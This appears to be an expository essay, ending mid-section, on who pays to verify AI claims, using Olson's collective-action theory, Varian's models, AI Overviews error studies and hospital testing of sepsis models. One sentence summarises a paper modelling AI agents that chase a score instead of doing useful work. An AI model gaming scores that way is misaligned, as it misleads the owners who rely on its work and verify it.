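# Who Checks AI Claims When Most Users Do Not: Large Customers, Litigants, Rivals, Regulators and Insurers

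## Why most users leave the checking of AI to others

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on two kinds of AI claim: statements in a system's output, and statements by the system's maker about its abilities or safety. Checking, or verifying, a claim means testing it against evidence independent of whoever made it. This takes time and often money, and the result is usually just as useful to people who contributed nothing, so most users have a reason to leave the work to someone else. The economist Mancur Olson gave an influential account of why groups fail to provide shared goods when members have this incentive, and he described an exception in which one member has so much to gain that it provides the shared good alone.

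In a typical case, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above many of its search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, describes the three links Google offered in support: a Facebook page of Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. To catch the error, a reader would have had to open all three, find that they didn't settle the date, and then track down a forty-year-old newspaper report. For nearly everyone who asks, a one-year error about a museum matters too little to justify that effort.

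Nobody has counted the people who received that date, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts the service's users at over 2 billion. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found 91% of the overviews accurate in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, Oumi estimated that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is rough. Nine per cent of all searches would be about 51 million an hour, so the estimate assumes that overviews appear on a large share of searches and that ordinary searches resemble the test questions. Google disputes the second assumption and says that the test, SimpleQA, which its competitor OpenAI built, contains errors. Even if the true figure were a tenth of 51 million, the overviews would still give millions of wrong answers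 an hour.

Some of these errors could seriously harm a reader. *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google removed its overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests, after *The Guardian* had found some of Google's health summaries misleading. A patient who might mistake an abnormal result for a normal one has good reason to want the answer checked, but someone who has to ask what the normal range is can rarely tell that the reply is misleading.

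### What there is to check

The smallest thing a user can check is a single output, such as a date, a summary or a paragraph of a draft. This takes a second source and enough knowledge to understand it. Occasionally the correction appears right beside the error. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview stated that no credible report of his death existed, directly above a headline about his death. Most readers get less help. In Oumi's February test, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October. Accuracy also rose over those months, so a reader who checked every answer would have caught a mistake about once in eleven tries in February, compared with once in seven in October, and would have had to work harder to find it. Better systems can therefore give users less reason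 to check any particular answer.

A claim about a model's capability or safety covers a range of behaviour, so a single counterexample rarely settles it. If a developer reports that its model answers nine questions in ten correctly, one wrong answer is consistent with that claim. The checker needs a large set of questions with dependable answers and a way to grade the replies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of measuring AI, lists the costs of a serious test: expert evaluators' time, procedures for validating the test, computing infrastructure, and contamination testing, which looks for test questions that were in the model's training data. Grading thousands of replies by hand is too slow, so companies like Oumi use AI systems, which make mistakes of their own. Safety claims are even harder to check. A checker who tries a hundred times to make a model assist with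 a crime, and fails, has some evidence that the model is safe but cannot be sure that the next attempt will fail too.

The remaining kind of claim concerns a product built on a model, and testing the model alone does not settle it. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3, the model beneath AI Overviews, gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Oumi put the figure for the overviews at 9%. The two figures come from different testers, but Google itself says the overviews are more accurate than the model alone because they draw on its search engine before replying. Using search can also introduce errors that questioning the model by itself would not reveal. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that ranked him first. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating.

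Checking a product therefore means running it as customers receive it, on the kind of question they ask, and doing so repeatedly, because Google's system may answer the same query differently seconds later. This takes a lot of work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* ran 55,393 queries over 40 days, compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the overviews cited, and found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. Oumi found that about half of all overviews contain something their sources do not support. The two results may be closer than they look, because Oumi counted answers rather than claims. An answer that makes six claims, each with an 11% chance of lacking support, will include at least one unsupported claim about half the time. A user who saw only the two headline figures could not easily work that out, so even reading other people's checks takes some effort.

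### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes street lighting and lighthouses among its examples. Free riding is using such a good while leaving others to provide it. The entry lists three conditions that tend to produce free riding, and all three apply to an ordinary chatbot user who wonders how often the model errs. What she can learn depends mainly on tests that other people run. A proper test of her own would take more effort than the knowledge is worth to her. Her decision to run one would also hardly affect what others do. She can read the results of any tests that others run, and her own handful of questions would settle very little even if nobody else tested the model.

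When users leave checking to others, some people may check and the rest benefit, or nobody may check at all. With AI claims the second outcome is easy to miss, because an untested claim looks much the same to a user as one that has survived testing.

The liver-test summaries show how a finding about a shared system becomes a public good. Once Google removed them, nobody who typed those searches saw them, including people who did not read *The Guardian*. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and buyers use to compare models, work similarly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that whoever builds one pays for it, while researchers, regulators, companies choosing a supplier and the general public all benefit. The paper concludes that private funding will produce too few benchmarks and predicts that the shortage will worsen as models improve, because deployment raises the stakes while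 builders must keep renewing their tests to tell the strongest models apart.

A finding has this public character only once it reaches outsiders, through publication, a repaired model or some other route. A company that discovers a fault in a model can keep the knowledge to itself. The knowledge then resembles what economists call a club good, such as a theatre performance, which many people can enjoy together but only if they are let in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies left to their own incentives will treat such knowledge as a competitive asset, so other firms will repeat errors that one firm has already found.

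Checking one's own document is a different matter. An accountant who finds a wrong figure in a report that a model drafted for her client has saved herself an embarrassment, and the gain is almost entirely hers, because nobody else has that report. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker in this position, who weighs the effort of scrutinising AI output against what she personally gets from it. When her employer adds a reward for visible checking, handing work to the AI unexamined becomes less attractive, especially to workers who check moderately well but had little reason of their own to bother. Any shortfall here lies between worker and employer, and those two can deal with it by themselves. (If the accountant notices that the model botches the same kind of sum every time, she has learned something of value to strangers. She has no particular reason to tell them.)

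Firms that check for themselves do not always check too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who decide how much AI capacity to run and how much to spend on verifying that their AI agents do useful work instead of chasing a score. If the firms face no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. Under a common risk, verification has the added benefit of making losses less likely. This result comes from a model economy, and the size of the common risk in the real one is unknown. Still, it suggests that free riding should be a problem mainly where a bad AI claim affects more than the party that could have checked it.

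People have reason to check the AI answers they mean to act on, but studies give mixed results on how often users check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often people using AI chat systems looked at the sources offered. On every platform fewer than a quarter did. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with about 22% hovering over a reference and 12% clicking on one. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. People describe themselves as somewhat more careful. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking to a moderate degree, and 38.9% said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to do it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions; 82 of them consulted sources outside the AI system for every question, and 63 never did.

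These people were checking, or failing to check, answers for their own use, so their behavior is not direct evidence of free riding. The study of references offers a simpler explanation for the low rates: the answers sounded plausible and people believed them. Trust and free riding are separate causes, and their effects probably add up. A user who does not click on a source for her own benefit is unlikely to do the longer work of measuring a model's error rate for everyone else's. Even the 82 diligent participants would have protected only themselves unless they told someone what they found.

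### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) sorts groups by whether their members have reason to supply a shared good. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as the first book-length study of the free rider problem.

A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to pay its whole cost. For example, a large bank and several thousand small shops might use the same model to answer customers, and the bank would lose millions if the model misstated prices. The bank would test the model even if no shop contributed, and the shops would benefit if the developer then fixed the faults the bank found. Olson claimed only that such a group can be presumed to get its good. If several members could each afford to pay, each may wait for another to do so.

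In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. Six hospitals that license the same tool for summarising patient records might be an example. None could justify paying for a full test alone, but each would notice if another dropped out of a joint one. Olson thought the outcome in such groups was indeterminate. The hospitals may or may not get their test, and they certainly will not get it without some coordination.

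A latent group is so large that no member's contribution is noticed, so no member has reason to contribute. Readers of AI Overviews form such a group, and so do chatbot users. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults said they use them for tasks at work. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, saw the same weakness in consumers generally, noting that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly in their interest. On his account, compulsion or a selective incentive can move a latent group to act. A selective incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person has contributed, such as a payment from a developer to users for each confirmed error.

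A group's type depends on more than its size. Olson noted that a group whose members have very unequal interests in a good is more likely to get it than another group of the same size. If a million casual users of a model are joined by one company whose business depends on it, the group may change from latent to privileged even though it has barely grown.

### Who has more at stake

That company has a concentrated stake, meaning that it gains or loses heavily depending on whether an AI claim is true. Five kinds of party have particular reason to check such claims. Large customers are exposed because a model's faults recur across everything they run on it. Litigants can win or avoid damages, and a German court has already held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026). Rival developers can gain market share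 when a competitor's claim proves false. Regulators have no such private return, a gain that only the checker receives, and act because a public mandate gives them the task. Insurers have to pay when an AI system causes a loss they cover, so they have a reason to examine the system before they sell the policy.

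## When one party gains enough to pay for checking alone

A large customer or an insurer can lose heavily from a false AI claim and still decide that checking it would cost too much. Olson worked out when one member of a group will pay alone for a good that the whole group shares. Let C be the total cost of some amount of the good, V the value of that amount to the whole group, and F the share of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the full cost if its benefit, F × V, is greater than C, which is the same as Olson's condition, F > C/V. If a test of a model costs a fifth of what it is worth to all the model's users together, a user who receives more than a fifth of the benefit gains by paying for the test alone.

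A bank that shares an AI model with a hundred million other users can still meet this condition. The other users lower F, the bank's share of the benefit from a test, but they also raise V, the total benefit. A test that saves the bank a million dollars is worth paying for if it costs less than that, however many other users it also helps. Olson noted that he could have made the same point from the individual's costs and benefits alone, but he kept the group in the formula because he wanted to study how its size affects supply.

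A member that decides to pay for checking must also decide how much to buy. Checking usually yields less as it goes on, since the most common faults tend to turn up first. The member keeps buying as long as another day of checking is worth more to it than the day costs, so it stops when its share F of the group's marginal benefit (the extra benefit from a little more checking) equals the marginal cost. The group would gain most if checking continued until the full marginal benefit fell to the marginal cost. A member with a quarter of the benefit therefore stops when another day would still give the group four times what it costs. For this reason, Olson expected such groups to get some of the good, but too little.

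### A worked example

In an invented example, many companies use the same model, and T days of checking are worth 40,000 × √T dollars to them in total. Because of the square root, each day adds less value than the one before. The first adds 40,000 dollars and the hundredth about 2,000. A day of checking costs 2,000 dollars.

The group's marginal benefit is 20,000/√T, which equals 2,000 when √T is 10, so the group does best with 100 days of checking. These cost 200,000 dollars and bring benefits of 400,000.

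A customer with F = 0.3 has a marginal benefit of 6,000/√T, which falls to 2,000 dollars, the cost of a day's checking, at 9 days. Nine days cost 18,000 dollars and are worth 120,000 to the group. The customer gets 36,000 of that, twice what it spent, and companies that paid nothing get the other 84,000. C/V is 0.15, well below F, so the customer meets Olson's condition. Yet the group gets less than a tenth of the checking that would serve it best. The customer declines a tenth day because it would gain only about 1,950 dollars from it, although the group would gain about 6,500.

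Another customer, with F = 0.1, would buy one day of checking if it were alone. But it already gets nine days free, and a tenth day would bring it about 650 dollars, so it buys none.

| Share of the benefit (F) | Days it would buy alone | Cost to the buyer ($) | Benefit to the buyer ($) | Benefit to everyone else ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 18,000 | 36,000 | 84,000 |
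| 0.5 | 25 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

With this benefit curve, the number of days a customer buys rises with the square of its share, so a customer with half the benefit buys only a quarter of the ideal amount. The gap widens as the group grows. If new users double the total benefit, the ideal amount rises from 100 days to 400. The customer with F = 0.3 now has a share of 0.15, but it still buys nine days because its own gain from a day of checking hasn't changed.

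The customer with F = 0.3 pays the entire cost of testing and gets 30% of the benefit. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he said in a footnote that he drew no moral conclusion from it. The large customer could threaten to test less unless the others contribute, but Olson thought such threats would rarely be credible, because a cutback hurts the large member more than the small one. The example only partly supports him. If the large customer cut its testing from nine days to four, it would lose 12,000 dollars of benefit but save 10,000 in costs, for a net loss of 2,000. The F = 0.1 customer would lose 4,000. The threat is still weak, because the large customer would be better off continuing to test for nine days, but a small customer that knew these figures might take it more seriously than Olson supposed.

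He also pointed to an effect that makes payment less one-sided when the members are people. Someone who has spent heavily on the shared good has less money left and grows more reluctant to spend, while those who got it free feel richer and may want more of it. The effect should be weaker for companies testing a model, because they compare the cost of testing with the losses it would prevent. One-sided payment is therefore more likely among business customers than among, say, neighbours paying for a garden.

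The group will voluntarily reach 100 days only if each member's share of the cost of every additional day equals its share of the benefit. The customer with F = 0.3 would then pay 600 dollars a day, the customer with F = 0.1 would pay 200, and both would want to stop at exactly 100 days. Under any other split, at least one member would pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, and would drop out early. To set the right split, the members would have to know one another's stakes, but each has a reason to understate its own.

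A group of customers is safest when one has a much larger stake than the rest, because two customers with similar stakes can end up with less testing than one alone. Suppose the second customer's share is 0.25 instead of 0.1, so that it would buy about six days of testing by itself. If both decide simultaneously, the larger customer still buys nine days and the other buys none. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security by the economist Hal Varian, shows that the result can change when one party moves first. If the larger customer can commit itself to doing no testing, the other will buy its six days. The larger customer then gains about 30,000 dollars without paying for any testing, compared with the 18,000 it would net by buying nine days itself. This would not work if the second customer's share were 0.1, because it would buy only one day, worth just 12,000 dollars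 to the larger customer.

All of this leaves out the cost of getting started. Olson expected the first unit of a shared good to be unusually expensive, because somebody may have to set up an organisation or buy something that comes only in large pieces. For a test of an AI model, this might be a set of questions with dependable answers and the people to maintain it. If that costs 20,000 dollars, the customer with F = 0.3 would spend 38,000 on nine days of testing and gain 36,000. A shorter test would not help, because the customer owes the 20,000 however long it tests, so neither it nor anyone with a smaller stake begins. The group goes from nine days of checking to none, although 100 days would still be worth 180,000 dollars more to the group than they cost.

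A customer with F = 0.32 would have bought about ten days of testing. Near the threshold, a small difference in stake or starting cost can decide whether a customer runs a substantial test or none. If a free public question set cut the starting cost by 3,000 dollars, the customer with F = 0.3 would pay for its nine days instead of none.

### When efforts add up and when only the best one counts

The example assumes that a day of checking is worth the same whoever does it, and that everyone's days add up. Varian calls this the total-effort case and compares it to builders who together strengthen the one wall that defends a city. In his best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the outcome depends on the greatest single effort. In his weakest-link case, the city has one wall of uneven height, and the city's safety depends on the lowest point.

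Measuring a model's error rate is close to a total-effort problem. If five customers each put 200 questions to the same model, the thousand answers give a more precise estimate than any one customer's set, as long as the questions and grading are comparable. Looking for a single fault is closer to a best-shot problem. If a developer says its product never reveals one customer's files to another, one reproducible leak refutes the claim, and a second laboratory that finds the same leak adds little. Attempts to break a model's safeguards fall between the two, because teams add to one another's work mostly when they try different methods.

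Economists differ on how much a privileged member helps when the good is of the best-shot kind. In Varian's model, the outcome is no better than when the good depends on total effort, because the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and does too little of it. Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, remark that a privileged group should in theory largely escape undersupply with such goods. The two views seem to rest on different assumptions about effort. In Varian's model, a little more work always makes success a little more likely, so a party that receives only part of the benefit stops too early. But some facts cost a fixed sum to establish, and spending less establishes nothing. A bank that pays 10,000 dollars to confirm that a model leaks files has confirmed it for everybody. Confirming a particular suspicion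 is like the bank's case, while searching for faults that nobody has yet suspected is closer to Varian's model.

Varian also treats total effort and best shot as cases where the same party ends up working. Judging by the numbers in the example, this may not hold when two stakes are close. Suppose the customer with F = 0.25 has already tested for about six days. If efforts add up, the customer with F = 0.3 will pay for nearly three more, bringing the total to nine. If only the best single effort counts, three days of its own are worth nothing to it. It would have to spend 18,000 dollars on nine days to gain about 6,000 dollars more than it already has for free. It therefore does no testing, and the group is left with six days. A tester can prevent this by publishing a record of everything tried, including the attempts that found nothing, so that the next tester can continue where the last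 one stopped.

In the weakest-link case, a privileged member helps little. If several departments write a client report with AI help and each checks only its own pages, one careless department can put a false figure in front of the client, however thorough the others are. Varian shows that in this case the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of checking for everyone, and that extra work by the party with the most at stake does not improve the result.

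Varian also finds that if parties differ in how easily they can check, and more of them join at random, a total-effort system becomes more reliable because someone is more likely to find the work easy, while a weakest-link system becomes less reliable because someone is also more likely to find it hard. The first result is a more hopeful view of large groups than Olson's. A model with a hundred million users is likely to have one or two who can test it easily, even if almost all the others never will. Those few may still do far less testing than so large a group needs.

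### Privileged groups in the laboratory

Reuben and Riedl tested Olson's prediction about self-interested members on 81 people at the University of Amsterdam, in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. Members kept the full value of any token they did not contribute. In the normal groups, each token in the pool returned 0.5 tokens to every member, so a selfish member would contribute nothing, although the group as a whole received 1.5. In the privileged groups, one randomly chosen member received 1.5 tokens for each token in the pool, and the other two received 0.5 each. That member would gain by contributing everything, whatever the others did.

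Some groups played only this game. In others, members saw what each person had contributed and could then punish one another, paying one token for every three the target lost. The averages over ten rounds were as follows.

| | Normal, no punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Normal, with punishment | Privileged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Group contribution (out of 60) | 12.63 | 26.04 | 47.19 | 37.08 |
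| Each low-return member (out of 20) | 4.21 | 4.50 | 15.73 | 9.32 |
| High-return member (out of 20) | none in group | 17.03 | none in group | 18.43 |

Without punishment, the results were close to Olson's prediction. Privileged groups contributed about twice as much as normal ones, and nearly all of the difference came from the member with the high return. By the last round, the average group contribution had fallen to 20.37 tokens, almost exactly the total if one member contributed everything and the other two contributed nothing.

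However, the high-return members gave 17 tokens on average when giving 20 would have earned them more, and they gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. Reuben and Riedl interpret this as a way of disciplining free riders, though it cost the high-return members money and lowered everyone else's earnings too. If companies behave the same way, a large customer might cut back a test that pays for itself because it resents the customers who contribute nothing. Resentment may affect a company's testing budget less than a person's tokens, but someone in the company still has to defend the budget to colleagues who ask why competitors get the results for free.

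Punishment removed the privileged groups' advantage. Normal groups nearly quadrupled their contributions, while privileged groups raised theirs by about two fifths. With only six groups of each kind, the remaining gap of ten tokens in favour of the normal groups may be chance (p = 0.120). But the low-return members, who faced identical payoffs in both kinds of group, gave significantly less when they shared a group with a high-return member. The high-return member punished others with little regard to how much they had given. After being punished, targets who had contributed nothing raised their contributions only about half as much as their counterparts in normal groups did. Reuben and Riedl suggest that people disagree about what is fair when one member profits so much more than the rest, so a penalty from that member carries less authority.

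The experiment also found exploitation of the great by the small, but only without punishment. In a privileged group, the high-return member receives 60% of the benefit from each token contributed (1.5 out of 2.5). Without punishment, it contributed about 65% of the tokens, slightly more than its share of the benefit but far below the 100% that theory predicts. With punishment, it contributed about half, less than its share of the benefit. Its earnings rose from 42.01 to 52.38 tokens a round, though that increase is only marginally significant, while those of the low-return members fell from 28.51 to 24.18.

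Most large AI customers cannot punish others for not contributing. A bank cannot fine a shop for failing to test a model. It can refuse to share its own results, which would give the shop a reason to pay but would also turn the public good into a club good. The groups without punishment are therefore the better guide to AI users, and in those groups a member with a large stake did help. However, the game did not test Olson's stopping rule, because each token returned as much as the last, so the high-return member never had a financial reason to stop partway.

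Reuben and Riedl varied only how much the members valued the good. Members of a real group may also differ in how much they can produce. A contribution from a more capable member brings everyone more, but one from a member who only values the good more highly does not. Among AI users, the rest of the group would therefore gain more from a day's testing by an unusually skilled party, such as a security company, than from a day's testing by one that only has more to lose. Skill and high stakes often go together, since a company with a lot at stake can hire skilled testers.

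### Gains that only the checker receives

The customer in the worked example tests the model because it uses the model, but many parties with concentrated stakes check for other reasons. A rival developer may not use its competitor's model and so may have no share of the users' benefit. If proving the competitor's claim false would bring it $50,000 in new sales, it will still spend up to $50,000 on the proof. If R is a private return of this kind, the condition for paying alone becomes F × V + R > C, which a party can meet even with no share of the users' benefit.

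Olson's idea of a by-product fits such a party better than his term "privileged member". He argued that large lobbying organisations gain their members and power through activities other than lobbying, and that their influence is a by-product of those activities. Litigants, rivals and insurers likewise check AI claims as a by-product of winning cases, selling models and avoiding losses on policies. Each may also use AI and gain a little from better models, but that gain would seldom cover the cost of checking.

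A party's motive affects how much it checks and what it looks at. A user who shares in the common benefit keeps checking as long as further faults are worth finding. A plaintiff who can win damages by proving one harmful answer has little reason to look for a second, and a rival will examine the claims that cost it sales, which may not be the ones that endanger users. Private returns can also lead parties to check one thing too much. Olson observed that what one firm captures in a market, another cannot obtain, which is not true of an ordinary public good. Two developers fighting over market share could therefore spend more on disputing a small difference in test scores than all their users would gain from knowing the answer.

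Damages can also make one party bear other people's losses. Varian shows that if the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost must bear everyone's losses from it, that party will choose the level of effort that is best for the group. In the worked example, a company liable for all users' losses would act as though F were 1 and pay for 100 days. For AI, this party would often be the developer, although its tests of its own model would not be independent. But damages can lead other people to check less, since a victim who expects full compensation no longer gains by avoiding the loss. Varian adds that if payments are too generous, some people may seek to be injured.

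Checking may mostly benefit the large customer that pays for it. The example counts 84,000 dollars in gains to the others on the assumption that every finding reaches them, and often it will not. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients may learn little that applies to another hospital's. A customer may also find it cheaper to protect itself than to get the shared model repaired, for instance by filtering the answers its own staff see. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* reports an experiment in which 200 people, in groups of four, faced a comparable choice. Each could meet a shared problem by paying into a private pool, which protected only its owner, or into a public pool, which protected the whole group, and self-reliance crowded out cooperation. A rich company can afford a good filter, so the member on whom a privileged group depends may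 be the one that can most easily stop contributing.

Regulators fit neither the privileged member nor the by-product very well. A public agency's reason for testing a chatbot is not that its own use of the chatbot justifies the expense. Its budget is, in a narrow sense, a private return to whoever receives it, but the money normally arrives whether or not the agency finds a false claim. The money comes from taxpayers, who cannot opt out on the grounds that others will pay. Tax-funded checking is therefore an example of the compulsion that Olson thought could get a latent group to act. The amount of checking then depends on how much legislators decide to spend, and no individual's share has to exceed C/V.

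### What happens when a public body pays as well

If an agency starts checking an AI model that a large customer already checks, the customer may check less. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which set out the standard economic model of this problem, showed that a small transfer of wealth among contributors to a public good does not change the total amount provided, because those who gain money give more and those who lose it give correspondingly less. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the same reasoning applies when a government taxes the contributors and buys the good itself. Private contributions fall by a dollar for every dollar the government spends, which economists call complete crowding out.

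Kondo and Glazer (2016), in *Governmental Provision of Public Goods Need Not Crowd Out Private Provision*, illustrate the reasoning with a television station to which a thousand people each give 300 dollars. The government then taxes each of them 100 dollars and gives the money to the station. If they all cut their gifts to 200 dollars, the station still has 300,000 dollars and each person has as much left for other things as before. They chose this outcome before the tax, so they have no reason to choose a different one now.

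In the worked example, if an agency paid for four days of checking, the customer with F = 0.3 would cut its own checking from nine days to five, leaving the group's total at nine. If the agency paid for 20 days, the customer would stop checking altogether, and the total would rise by only 11 days. This offset does not depend on who pays the tax, because the customer wants nine days in total however rich it is. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, wealth does matter. If the tax falls on people who were contributing nothing, the contributor is in effect better off and spends part of the gain on more of the good, so the total rises somewhat.

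Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, show that public funding stops displacing private giving one for one as soon as the tax on anyone exceeds what that person would have given voluntarily. Nearly all users of AI give nothing towards checking it, so almost any general tax would exceed that amount. They also point out that in a large economy voluntary supply falls far short of the best level, and that a government can come close to that level simply by raising enough in taxes. Crowding out is therefore mainly a problem for small public programmes that repeat what a private party was about to do. An agency that uses legal powers to examine a developer's internal records does something no customer could have done, and the model gives no reason to expect customers to test less because of it.

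A small party that has stopped contributing will not start again when a larger party contributes more. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, proves this with diagrams of the two-party case. On this model, an agency could not encourage small customers to contribute by setting an example.

Evidence from charities suggests that crowding out is usually partial. Kondo and Glazer cite an American study in which each additional dollar of government money displaced 28 cents of private giving, and a study of 300 British charities that found no significant displacement. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* also found incomplete crowding out in the laboratory, where people who paid a tax towards the good cooperated more than the theory predicted. He took this as evidence that people get some private satisfaction from giving. A bank's risk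 department presumably gets little satisfaction from giving other banks free test results, so the charity figures may understate how readily a company would drop its own tests once a public body offered to run them.

A government can avoid some of this by subsidising private checkers instead of replacing them. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy rate always increases the supply of a public good if taxpayers fund the subsidy in fixed proportions and people want more of both private and public goods as they grow richer. Suppose the government pays half the price of each day of testing in the worked example, and the customer with F = 0.3 pays a tenth of the taxes that fund the subsidy. Each day then costs this customer 1,100 dollars (1,000 directly and 100 in tax), and the customer buys almost 30 days instead of nine. The subsidy costs the government about 30,000 dollars. The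 government would have to spend 60,000 dollars to provide 30 days by itself, because the customer would stop testing.

Whether this works depends on how the subsidy is funded. Andreoni and Bergstrom compare it with a scheme in which the government collects a fixed sum in taxes, pays subsidies out of that sum and spends the rest on the public good, so each subsidy leaves less for the government to spend on the good itself. Suppose a day of testing costs 2,000 dollars. If a customer pays half and the agency pays the other half from its own testing budget, the agency can afford half a day less elsewhere. The customer has paid 1,000 dollars for a net gain of half a day, the same price as without the subsidy, so it has no reason to buy more.

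## Large customers who test the models they share with others

Hospitals are the best-documented example of large customers that check AI models. Many American hospitals get predictive models from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Hundreds of other hospitals may use the same model. It turns the data in a chart into a score, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the vendor has overstated how well the score works, nurses waste time on false alarms and some patients get treatment too late. Unlike most users of AI, hospitals learn within days what happened to each patient and can compare that with the score.

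### How a hospital tests a model

A hospital that tests a model starts with its own cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by four American health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They tested a model made by Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States. They analysed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, including every eligible adult over a continuous period at each site. If staff had picked the cases, the sample would probably have contained too many dramatic ones.

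To compare the model's scores with what happened to patients, the hospitals defined sepsis independently of the model. They counted a patient as septic if doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, which shows they suspected an infection, and the patient's organs had begun to fail at about the same time. They discarded every score from after that point, since a warning about a patient who already has sepsis predicts nothing. They then repeated the comparison with the cutoff at the moment a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood lactate test, because an alarm is of little use to a doctor who has already acted on the same suspicion. When the model flagged a septic patient in advance, its typical lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

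Hospitals keep checking a model after they start using it, because patients and record-keeping change and the model's accuracy can drift. All four systems had used Epic's first sepsis model before adopting its second. When they switched, they left the old one running silently so that both versions scored the same patients.

A hospital that gets poor results can change the score that triggers the alarm, switch the model off, or complain to the vendor. The first two protect only its own patients, because only the vendor can repair the model for every hospital that uses it.

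This procedure works better for predictions than for generative AI, which writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of hospitals used AI to write consultation notes in 2025. What happens to a patient later will not reliably show whether a note left out an allergy. Someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, which is slow work for highly paid staff.

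### Which hospitals test

In January 2025 Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four co-authors published one of the first national studies of this testing, in *Health Affairs*. They analysed 2,425 acute-care hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models (McDill, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, 2025). The paper, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), found that 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, which here means working less well for some groups of patients than for others. So about 40% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models and had tested their accuracy.

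The 61% seems to cover only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Adding those that tested some or a few brings the 2023 figure to about 80%. Neither figure shows much about how well hospitals tested, since the survey relied on their own reports and a hospital could count a brief look at last month's alerts as an evaluation.

Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built models in-house, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Nong and colleagues explain the first pattern by saying that building and testing models take similar skills, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals also tested more often when they used models to predict inpatients' risks than when they used them for billing. This fits the idea that people check more when the stakes are higher, although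 Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals underestimate the risks of the administrative tools.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that in the next wave of the survey, in 2024, the share of users testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose to 70.7%, from 62.6% a year earlier, and the share testing for bias rose to 56.9%, from 45%. But the survey's breakdown by type of hospital shows that almost all of the gains were at hospitals in multi-hospital systems.

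| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Users that test all or most models for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Users that test all or most models for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |

The number of beds matters much less. Among hospitals that used models, 65% of those with fewer than 100 beds tested them for accuracy in 2024, against 74% of those with 400 or more. The size of the organisation that decides whether to test seems to matter more. A company with eight hospitals can hire one team, build one set of cases and use the results in all eight. The survey asked about tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small member hospital could truthfully answer yes because its parent had done the work. The parent can recover the cost from its members'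 budgets, but an independent hospital has no parent to test for it.

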